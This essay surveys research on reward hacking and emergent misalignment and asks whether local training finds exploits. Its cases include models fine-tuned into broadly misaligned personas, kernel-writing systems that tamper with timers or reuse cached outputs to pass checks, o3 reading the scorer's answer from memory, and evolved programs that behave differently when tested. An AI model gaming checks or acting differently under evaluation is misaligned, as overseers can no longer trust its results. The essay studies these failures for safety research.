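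This supports the critics of the argmax picture. If a harmful plan requires a complicated rule that doesn't affect the training score, training is unlikely to find it. But the experiment used small image classifiers and compared only functions that fitted the training data equally well. Training may favour an exploit that earns more reward even if it is more complex. Exploits can also be simple. The help desk's plan 10, closing every ticket on arrival, is a much simpler rule than answering customers' questions.

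### Narrow training, broad misalignment

The best-known case of a narrow update changing behaviour broadly comes from Betley and colleagues. They trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws, then asked them questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them misogynistic or expressing a wish to destroy humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

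Drake and Eberstadt trained a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same insecure code, using adapters of various ranks and full fine-tuning. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code.

| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% |

The rank-1 adapter, the most restricted method, caused the most misalignment. Full fine-tuning caused less, even though it shifted the network's internal activity about 1.75 times as far.

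Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Strengthening a direction that already exists in the model's internal activity, one that corresponds to a malicious character or "persona", takes less capacity. With a larger update, the model can learn just the narrow skill. To test whether this direction causes the behaviour, they added it to a model that had not received the harmful training. On average, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. In another model that was already misaligned, removing that model's own persona direction cut the rate from 21% to 10%.

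This doesn't make full fine-tuning safe. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. Steering a smaller model away from the persona direction during this training backfired, raising the rate from 24% to 50%. All of these results come from one family of models, and some from a single training run. The high rate with rank-1 adapters didn't appear in the family's smaller models.

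Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving inaccurate answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. The reward was only a number, with no examples of malicious text, but training on several of these subjects made the model misaligned well outside them. In a related experiment, after supervised training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

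The researchers also fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure-code training with a small update, by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. A small change in weights can therefore turn a well-behaved model into a misaligned one, or the reverse.

Emergent misalignment may also be less sweeping than it first appears. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the base model's internal activity to measure how closely 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations resembled the harmful training data. The further a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

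These results suggest that the harm spreads to nearby prompts and fades with distance, which supports the idea that training has local effects. But it is hard to tell from the wording which prompts are near in this sense. When Li and colleagues appended a few random tokens to a question, the harm score varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, and they couldn't use their distance measure to predict which additions would make the answers worse. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning.

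The narrow training data is another reason for caution. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on a single narrow dataset is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These experiments show that small updates can cause large changes in behaviour, but their rates don't measure how often ordinary training does so.

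Reward hacking is closer to what happens in practice. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight, so the misbehaviour went beyond the test the models had learned to exploit in training.

### One set of weights for every prompt

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model's existing exploits more common. In some studies, trained models mostly repeated exploits that their base models already used, while in others, training amplified them. In one of the latter, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in production training led to broader misalignment. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe this disagreement in *Wrong the Same Way* and suggest that part of the answer is that a model uses the same weights for every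 prompt.

The researchers tested the idea on a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 weights and solved 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. A *verifier*, a program that checks an answer and returns a score, accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer for each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's total number of errors fixed. They measured the *hack fraction*, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the problems.

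The base model had an accuracy of 44% and a hack fraction of 0.128. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty would keep the same hack fraction, because the verifier gives right answers and accepted wrong answers equal rewards. Actual training behaved differently:

| Problems sharing each accepted wrong answer | Hack fraction after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 97.4% |
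| All 64 | 0.160 | 84.0% |

The explanation follows from the way reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average. Suppose the network passes the verifier on a share V of its attempts. On a problem where the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer, giving that answer earns a reward of 1, which is 1 − V above average. On a problem where the verifier rejects it, the same answer earns 0, which is V below average. If the verifier accepts the answer on a share u of the problems, and the network gives it equally often on all of them, the average push on that answer is proportional to

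u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Because the problems share weights, these pushes add up, so training tends to spread a wrong answer that works on most problems and suppress one that works on only a few. The effect can also reverse during training. An exploit that works on 60% of problems would become more common while the network passes half the time, then less common once it passes 90% of the time. This formula is a simplification and doesn't reliably predict whether a given exploit will end up more or less common than it started.

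The researchers checked the explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then had almost no effect on the hack fraction. When all 64 problems shared a wrong answer, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification on its own, because it averages ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, half of which ended below the starting value. Other training methods gave clearer results. With GRPO, an algorithm common in training reasoning models, the hack fraction rose by 0.66 when all the problems shared a wrong answer. With plain gradient steps, it reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. At high learning rates, even wrong answers that worked on only one problem became more common. Hacking was consistently more common when more problems shared a wrong answer, but whether it rose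 or fell from its starting level depended on step size.

A strong KL penalty didn't fix this. For wrong answers that worked on only one problem, the penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting value, which prevented training from suppressing them. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The experiment also suggests that when people repair a verifier, it matters which errors they remove, not only how many. The researchers started from a model with both kinds of error and removed either the shared wrong answer or an equal number of scattered ones. Removing the shared one left the network's accuracy 8 points higher in one setting and 38 points higher in another than removing the scattered ones.

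In the help desk example, closing tickets on arrival scores well on every kind of ticket, so training on each kind reinforces it. If the trick worked only on billing disputes, training on all the other tickets would push against it. It isn't yet clear how far this carries over to large language models, because the researchers planted the wrong answers during earlier training and each shared exploit was an identical two-digit number. A language model's exploits would more often share a general approach than exact wording.

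### From an ordinary action to an extreme outcome

A model's effects can change substantially even if its behaviour hardly changes. Suppose an agent frees disk space by deleting temporary folders. One day a setting points to the wrong folder, and the agent deletes the only copy of a customer database. The command has the same form as thousands of harmless ones, and the original model might have issued it too. Similarly, a payment to a fraudster can look just like a payment to a supplier.

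Training can make a rare failure more likely without much visible change in behaviour. Suppose that an agent pays invoices and skips the check on the recipient's account once in 10,000 payments. Training that rewards speed raises this to once in 100. The agent still makes the check 99% of the time, and a test of 50 payments has about a 60% chance of finding no skipped checks. But over 10,000 payments, the expected number of unchecked ones rises from 1 to 100, and any of them could be a large transfer to the wrong person.

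An extreme outcome is not necessarily an extreme optimum. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, any sensible objective would give the result a low score. Such accidents show that a system can cause great harm while staying near its starting point, but they aren't evidence that it was searching for a harmful plan. The worry about optimization applies when the objective rewards the damaging action, as when an agent that must make every software test pass deletes the tests that fail.

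The damage an action can do also depends on the system's permissions and whether people can reverse the action. A backup makes a deletion recoverable, and a spending limit caps the loss from a bad payment, however far training has moved the model from its starting weights.

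## Why weak, local optimizers still find exploits

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have seen systems that improved only by small steps find exploits, and many of those systems were tiny by today's standards. In the help-desk example, though, the hill climb from plan 3 stopped at plan 6 and never reached the exploit at plan 10. Critics of the argmax picture expect most local searches to end similarly.

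### Games and simulators

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play eight Atari video games with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s that doesn't calculate gradients. It starts from one random list of weights. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds random noise to each, and plays one game with each. It then averages the 50 best copies, counting the highest scorers most, and starts the next round from the result. Each network had about 1.7 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model.

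In the game Q\*bert, the player jumps between platforms to complete each level. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. Because of a bug, the game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The previous record was about 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who breed programs by artificial selection. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

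Another network found a way to earn points without completing the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life, and the network kept repeating the trick.

The search was unreliable as well as weak. The network that found the previously unknown bug got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. It averaged about 263,000 points, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. The same method missed an obvious improvement in the underwater game Seaquest, where most runs got stuck diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

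Optimizers can find exploits in software that works as designed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players. The mistake was to assume that the score measured racing. As DeepMind (2020) points out, the points for hitting targets made circling the optimal policy.

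In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite score. They used a policy with 1.6 million weights and trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits the size of each update.

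After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected progress to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to "surf" by climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

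Lehman and colleagues describe many similar cases from artificial evolution, where a program randomly changes a population of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but they grew tall and fell over. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and quickly got nearly perfect results. The software applied a force that would have killed a real pilot, but the number was so large that it overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A planner that relies on a learned model of the world can exploit that model's errors in the same way.

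### A tax schedule

Rules written for people also have gaps that simple learners can find. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. A separate policy sets the tax rates and can change them in each of ten tax periods. Both the agents and the tax policy learn by reinforcement learning.

The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their total tax. This works when higher income faces a lower rate. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the tax in each period is 40% of the first 100 coins and 10% of the rest:

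| Income in period 1 | Income in period 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 90 | 110 | 77 |
| 50 | 150 | 65 |
| 0 | 200 | 50 |

An agent that delays a little income saves a little tax, and delaying more saves more, so it can reach the full scheme gradually without understanding tax law.

Despite the gaming, the learned taxes still balanced equality and productivity better than the alternatives, scoring 16% higher than the next best on the product of the two. A rule can still serve its purpose when agents exploit it, even if the exploitation does some harm.

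### Searches that write programs

More recent systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, search for computer programs and use a language model to suggest changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains AlphaEvolve as an extension of ordinary local search. To find a network of points with as many links as possible and no triangles, a simple search would add or remove one link at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes the program that produces the network. The language model writes variations on the better programs, a verifier runs and scores them, and the best become the basis for the next round.

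In the system's usual mode, each of these programs is itself a search algorithm that has perhaps 100 seconds to find the best mathematical object it can. One small edit to a program can therefore start a search through millions of candidates, so the system explores objects much more broadly than it changes programs.

Researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it improved on the best known results for several of them. It also exploited leaky verifiers to score well without solving the actual problem. For example, if a function has to stay positive everywhere but the verifier checks it at only 1,000 points, the search may settle on a function that is positive at those points and negative in between.

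Systems that write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, have also found exploits. These systems are meant to make kernels faster without changing their results. In February 2025, Sakana AI admitted that its system, which combined a language model with evolutionary search, had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In some cases this let the system avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company made the admission after outsiders failed to confirm its claimed speedups.

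*Kevin* (2025) describes a bug of this type in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The test program ran a correct reference kernel first, then gave the new kernel the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer would pass because the old results filled in the rest. Running the new kernel first fixed the problem.

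In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a later paper from Sakana, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such flaws had mattered. They ran an improved search on 200 KernelBench tasks. In each round, language models proposed eight kernels and the system tested only the four most promising on real hardware, so the search was far from exhaustive. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

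In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained with gradient-based reinforcement learning exploited a different flaw in the same benchmark. It wrote kernels that moved work onto extra processing queues, which distorted the timing and produced a reported speedup of 18 times with no change in the real speed.

### How small steps lead to an exploit

A local search can reach an exploit if each step on the way there improves the score. In the help desk case, the dip in score at plans 7 and 8 would stop such a search only if the company adopted one whole plan at a time, but a trained policy can mix plans.

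Suppose the software follows plan 6 for 99% of tickets and closes the other 1% on arrival, as in plan 10. If the result is a weighted average of the two plans, the proxy score rises from 65 to 65.35, while the share of problems solved falls from 58% to about 57.4%. The proxy score keeps rising with every additional ticket closed on arrival, all the way to plan 10.

The company may still be safe if the software never tries closing a ticket on arrival, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action that it never samples. Long training weakens this protection. If the software closes one ticket in a million on arrival, ten million tickets will contain about ten examples. Each example earns an above-average reward and makes the next slightly more likely. Exploration bonuses, which reward agents for trying unfamiliar things, can also affect how soon an example appears.

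Many of the exploits above are close to ordinary behaviour in this sense. An agent in CoastRunners has to hit targets to score, so turning back to hit the same ones again is a modest change. With the KernelBench bug, a kernel that skips a tenth of the calculation can still pass and be slightly faster than one that does the full calculation, and a kernel that skips half can be faster still. The hide-and-seek agents had learned to use ramps and move boxes long before they combined the two skills to surf on boxes.

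Lehman and colleagues observe that exploits can also be easier to find than the intended solution. For example, it is easier to evolve a tall body that falls over than limbs coordinated enough to walk. Another example from their collection shows why, although it involves a legitimate solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected the robots to steer smoothly, but many reached the light by spinning in loops. A very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, and only a tiny share produced the delicate balance needed for smooth steering. A search that starts at random is therefore more likely to begin near settings that produce spinning.

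The same reasoning explains why local search misses some exploits. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly enough to be improved step by step, and that it sometimes does poorly otherwise. Local search could miss an exploit that needs twenty exact actions and gives no reward until the last, even if that exploit had the highest score.

How far a search can jump also depends on what suggests the next candidate. Random noise rarely produces a working program, but a language model can write an entirely new one in a single step. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its code instead searched the memory of the scoring program's running functions for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that.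 No series of slightly faster kernels leads to this trick. The model needed to know how such scoring programs work, which it had learned before the task began.

### Climbing a proxy and sampling from it

The cases show that small steps can reach exploits, but not whether small steps are worse than other ways of getting a high score. Garrabrant asked this about gradient descent and random sampling. In Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment, points reached by climbing the proxy had lower true value than random points with the same proxy score.

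Both networks had three hidden layers of ten units each. The experimenters first trained the true function on 1,023 random points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could copy them easily. They then took a million random points, before and after the climb, sorted them into narrow bands of proxy score, and compared true values within each band. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

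Climbing produces higher proxy scores, so sorting points into bands by proxy score makes the comparison fair. As a check, the experimenters replaced climbing with drawing 100 points and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Within a band, the true values then matched those of ordinary random points, as expected.

One reply to Garrabrant suggests an explanation. Write the proxy as U = V + W, where V is the true value and W is the error. The slopes add up in the same way:

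∇U = ∇V + ∇W

A climber follows the combined slope of V and the error W, so whichever is steeper has more influence on its direction. If W has many narrow peaks with broad bases, a climber will often end up on one, though a random point rarely would. If W changes only gently, climbing mostly raises V. This would explain the reversal that occurred when the experimenters trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes, because such training makes ∇W small near the training points, even if W itself is large. For example, a proxy that overrates every plan by 20 points doesn't change a climber's direction, because the error has no slope.

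Developers rarely train a reward to have accurate slopes. They are more likely to train it on judgements of finished answers, which resembles the version of the experiment in which climbing did worse. Still, several replies doubted that we can learn much about real goals from random functions. People choose a proxy because they believe it causes or reflects what they want, and their mistakes have a structure that random errors lack.

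Comparing points at equal scores also leaves out the main advantage of climbing, which is reaching scores random sampling never would. Researchers sometimes measure a search in bits, where *n* bits means picking the best of 2ⁿ random samples. One commenter guessed that gradient descent on an image classifier is worth at least thousands of bits. Matching even 1,000 bits by random sampling would take about 10³⁰¹ samples. Local search is weak compared with a search of every possible plan, but far stronger than any random sampling people could carry out.

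### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why the true reward sometimes peaks and then falls as training continues.

A cleaning robot washes windows and vacuums rooms. A room uses twice as much battery as a window, and a full battery is enough for ten windows, so

windows + 2 × rooms ≤ 10

The owner values a clean room and a clean window equally, but the proxy counts only rooms. The robot currently washes four windows and vacuums no rooms, which leaves battery to spare. Training moves it in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

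| Stage | Windows | Rooms | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Battery limit reached | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| End of training | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At first the robot adds rooms without giving up any windows, so both the proxy and the true value rise. Once it reaches the battery limit, it has to give up two windows for each extra room, so the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls. Every step is a small improvement on the proxy, and nothing about the proxy changes when the true value starts to fall.

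For a general policy, the occupancy measure takes the place of the two totals. The average reward is then

J = Σ (how often the policy takes each action in each situation) × (its reward)

A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its occupancies, which measure how often it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy moves the policy through the interior until it hits a face, then along that face to the next. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the first stretch through the interior always raises both. Each new face then turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and any turn may start to lower the true reward. More optimization is therefore riskier, and proxies at a smaller angle to the true reward are safer.

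A linear function on such a solid has no local peaks to get stuck on, so a method that kept moving uphill would reach the proxy's global maximum, however small its steps. Real neural networks lack this guarantee because they can't represent every policy and they learn from limited samples. These limits cause their failures to find extreme optima, and better networks and more samples reduce those failures.

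A small change in the proxy can also completely change the outcome of training. If the robot's proxy gave a window slightly less than half the credit of a room, training would still end with five rooms and no windows, but if it gave slightly more than half, training would end with ten windows and no rooms. Karwowski and colleagues show a similar jump in an example with two situations and two actions, where the policy ends at a different corner once the angle between the rewards passes a threshold.

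They use this geometry to work out when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle that the proxy could plausibly make with the true reward, and let |R| be the length of the proxy reward, treated as an arrow. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved) < |R| × sin θ

where the distance is between occupancies. For the robot, |R| is 1 and θ is 45°, so the threshold is about 0.71. Before the battery limit, the proxy gains 1 for each unit of distance. Afterwards, gaining one room means giving up two windows, a distance of √5, so the gain per unit is only about 0.45. The rule stops the robot at four windows and three rooms, the best point on its path.

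The rule depends on knowing θ. If the owner assumed the proxy was within 20° of the true reward, the threshold would be 0.34 and the robot would continue to the end. Too much caution can also lose value. If the owner really values a window a quarter as much as a room, continuing to five rooms would raise the true value from 4 to 5, but a rule set for 45° would still stop early.

In the researchers' simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward when they gave it the correct angle, but it also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Applying it to a large system would require estimates of the occupancies, which may be noisy and take substantial resources to obtain.

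### How common exploits are

The best-known cases are poor evidence of how often exploits occur, because people remember surprising failures and forget ordinary successes. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended goal and the measured one is probably the most common way that artificial evolution surprises people, but this judgement covers only surprises, not all experiments.

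Some studies report how many cases they examined as well as how many went wrong. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found their Q\*bert bug in one game out of eight. Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward peak and fall in 19.3% of their trials, though only with random rewards in small environments. They also cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxies by hand for several environments and showed that most led to reward hacking. That result is better evidence of what happens once a reward has a serious flaw than of how often rewards have one.

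*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another set of kernel-writing tasks for AI agents, is closer to practical work. Its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) as exploits.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions so that they report shorter times | 134 | 3.3% |
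| Hiding work where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving the correct output during the check and reusing it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common exploit, reducing precision for speed, is the closest to ordinary engineering, since programmers often do the same when the task allows it. Interfering with the timer is much harder to mistake for honest work, but it still appeared in more than 3% of submissions. The total leaves out any exploits that the checks missed and may include some honest attempts that they misjudged. It also comes from capable language models working on tasks where the goal was speed, so it can't be applied directly to other kinds of work.

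These figures rule out the claim that practical optimizers almost never find exploits. The rates vary too much to summarize with one number, and they depend heavily on how good the evaluation is. Fixing the order of two steps in KernelBench eliminated one exploit without any change to the optimizer.

### From a bug to serious harm

A fake high score in Q\*bert is harmless, and people fixed most of these problems once they noticed them. Sims changed his simulation so that creatures couldn't gain speed by falling. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving code to pass tests. It once made a sorting program always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. Another time, one of its candidates deleted the files containing the target answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to every candidate. The researchers responded by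 improving the tests or forbidding certain behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

The catastrophic plans in arguments about AI risk also differ from these exploits. Taking control of a company or a country would require many steps, most of which earn no reward by themselves, and a failed attempt would probably lead people to shut the system down. The exploits above either earned reward immediately or combined skills that had already earned reward separately. They are strong evidence that local search finds flaws when there are rewards along the way, but little evidence of whether it would find a plan that earns reward only at the end.

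The stories that Lehman and colleagues collected are more informative about another part of the critics' case, that developers will notice bad behaviour and select against it. In one story, the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

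Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but speeds kept rising. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. These programs couldn't plan or understand that anyone was testing them, but deleting the ones that failed was enough to favour those that behaved differently when tested.

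## What a KL penalty permits

A KL penalty lowers a policy's score for departing from its base model, but it doesn't rule out anything the base model might do. An exploit that is very rare in the base model can still become the policy's usual behavior if its reward outweighs the penalty. A short calculation shows how much reward this requires.

### The best policy under the penalty

Write π₀ for the base model and r(x) for the reward of an output x. In this notation, the penalized objective described earlier is

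J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The policy that maximizes it is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β ln[π\*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z, and substitute that for the reward in J. The result is

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never above zero and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of actions.

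The constant Z cancels when we compare two outputs:

π\*(x)/π\*(y) = π₀(x)/π₀(y) × exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β)

Each extra β of reward multiplies an output's odds by about 2.7. If the base model gives an output zero probability, its probability stays at zero, however high its reward. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so this rules out very few outputs.

### A one-in-a-million exploit

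Suppose that the base model produces a certain exploit once in a million outputs. The exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The formula gives these results:

| β | Probability of the exploit | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.08 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The exploit reaches 50% when β is 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.072. Its frequency changes abruptly around that point. A developer who tried β = 0.1 would see the exploit in about one output in 50, and halving β to 0.05 would produce it in nearly every output.

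Making the exploit certain produces a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, less than the exploit's reward of 1. At β = 0.1 it is 1.38, which exceeds the reward. The exploit's advantage over other outputs matters more than its reward alone. If everything else earned 0.8, the policy wouldn't switch to the exploit until β fell to about 0.014.

### The penalty as a Bayesian update

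*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and exp(r(x)/β) is the weight of evidence for each output.

Suppose the base model gives a rude reply 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time, and readers find the rude reply inoffensive with probability 0.1 and the polite one with probability 0.9. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1, each reply's base probability is multiplied by its probability of being found inoffensive. This gives 0.08 for the rude reply and 0.18 for the polite one, so the polite reply's share rises to 69%. That is also the share of polite replies among the base model's replies that readers find inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the same evidence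 counts twice, and the share rises to 95%.

On this reading, β expresses how far to trust the reward. In the exploit example, setting β = 0.05 means treating the reward as evidence of 485 million to one in the exploit's favour, which is far more confidence than a learned reward model could justify. With no penalty, the evidence counts as infinitely strong, and the best policy is again argmax search, which always produces the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be a poor result even with a perfect reward, because the model's outputs would lose all their variety.

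Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask whether trained models behave like updated versions of their base models. If they do, fine-tuning selects from what the base model could already predict, such as the writing of a particularly helpful person. Alternatively, training may turn the model's ability to predict goal-directed people into an agent with its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues find the first possibility plausible but uncertain. Even if it is correct, the reward may not determine what the model has updated on. Rewarding helpful answers could produce a model that predicts a helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful. They recommend bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output's probability can grow by a factor of more than exp(1/β).

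Real training only approximates π\*. The network may be unable to represent it, and training usually stops before it converges. Training also uses a limited number of samples. The one-in-a-million exploit has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 outputs from the base model, so a training run could miss an exploit that is almost certain under π\*.

Training can also go wrong in ways the formula doesn't predict. Hubinger and colleagues describe *mode collapse*, in which a model settles on one kind of high-reward answer and neglects others that are just as good. The best policy would keep equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Training also failed to do this in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen.

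### How far a KL budget can raise a rare event

A more general limit applies to any reward and any training method. Let ε be the probability of some event under the base model, and let K be the KL budget. Then

probability of the event under the new policy ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

This follows from a standard inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use for a related purpose. For any quantity f,

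average of f under π ≤ K + ln(average of exp(f) under π₀)

Let f equal ln(1/ε) when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of exp(f) under the base model is then ε × (1/ε) + (1 − ε), which is less than 2. The average of f under the new policy is the event's probability times ln(1/ε). Dividing by ln(1/ε) gives the limit.

| KL budget (nats) | Limit for a one-in-a-million event | Limit for a one-in-a-billion event |
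|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 77% | 52% |

The limit is slightly loose. With one nat, a policy can actually raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 9.5%, which is still a 95,000-fold increase. Rarity gives little protection because its effect is only logarithmic. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats to the KL divergence needed to make it certain. Small differences also add up over a long output. Models write text in short pieces called tokens, and a 500-token reply that averages 0.01 nats per token uses five nats.

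### Quantilizers

A limit on KL divergence lets a policy use all of its allowed divergence to make one unlikely output more probable. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, instead limits how much the probability of each output can rise. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the method. The system ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score, then chooses at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

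The top fraction has a total probability of q, so scaling it up to 1 multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. Actions below the cutoff fall to zero, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q at 1%, the one-in-a-million exploit has a probability of at most one in 10,000. This quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is about 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by the same KL budget could use the exploit 38% of the time.

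A KL penalty can have a similar effect if the reward depends only on rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores each output by the share of the base model's outputs that it beats. With β at 0.1, only the top 23% of outputs become more likely, and with β at 0.01, only the top 5%. If ties are rare, the formula for π\* multiplies the top output's probability by only about 1/β, so an exploit with an enormous raw reward gains no more than one that narrowly beats every ordinary reply.

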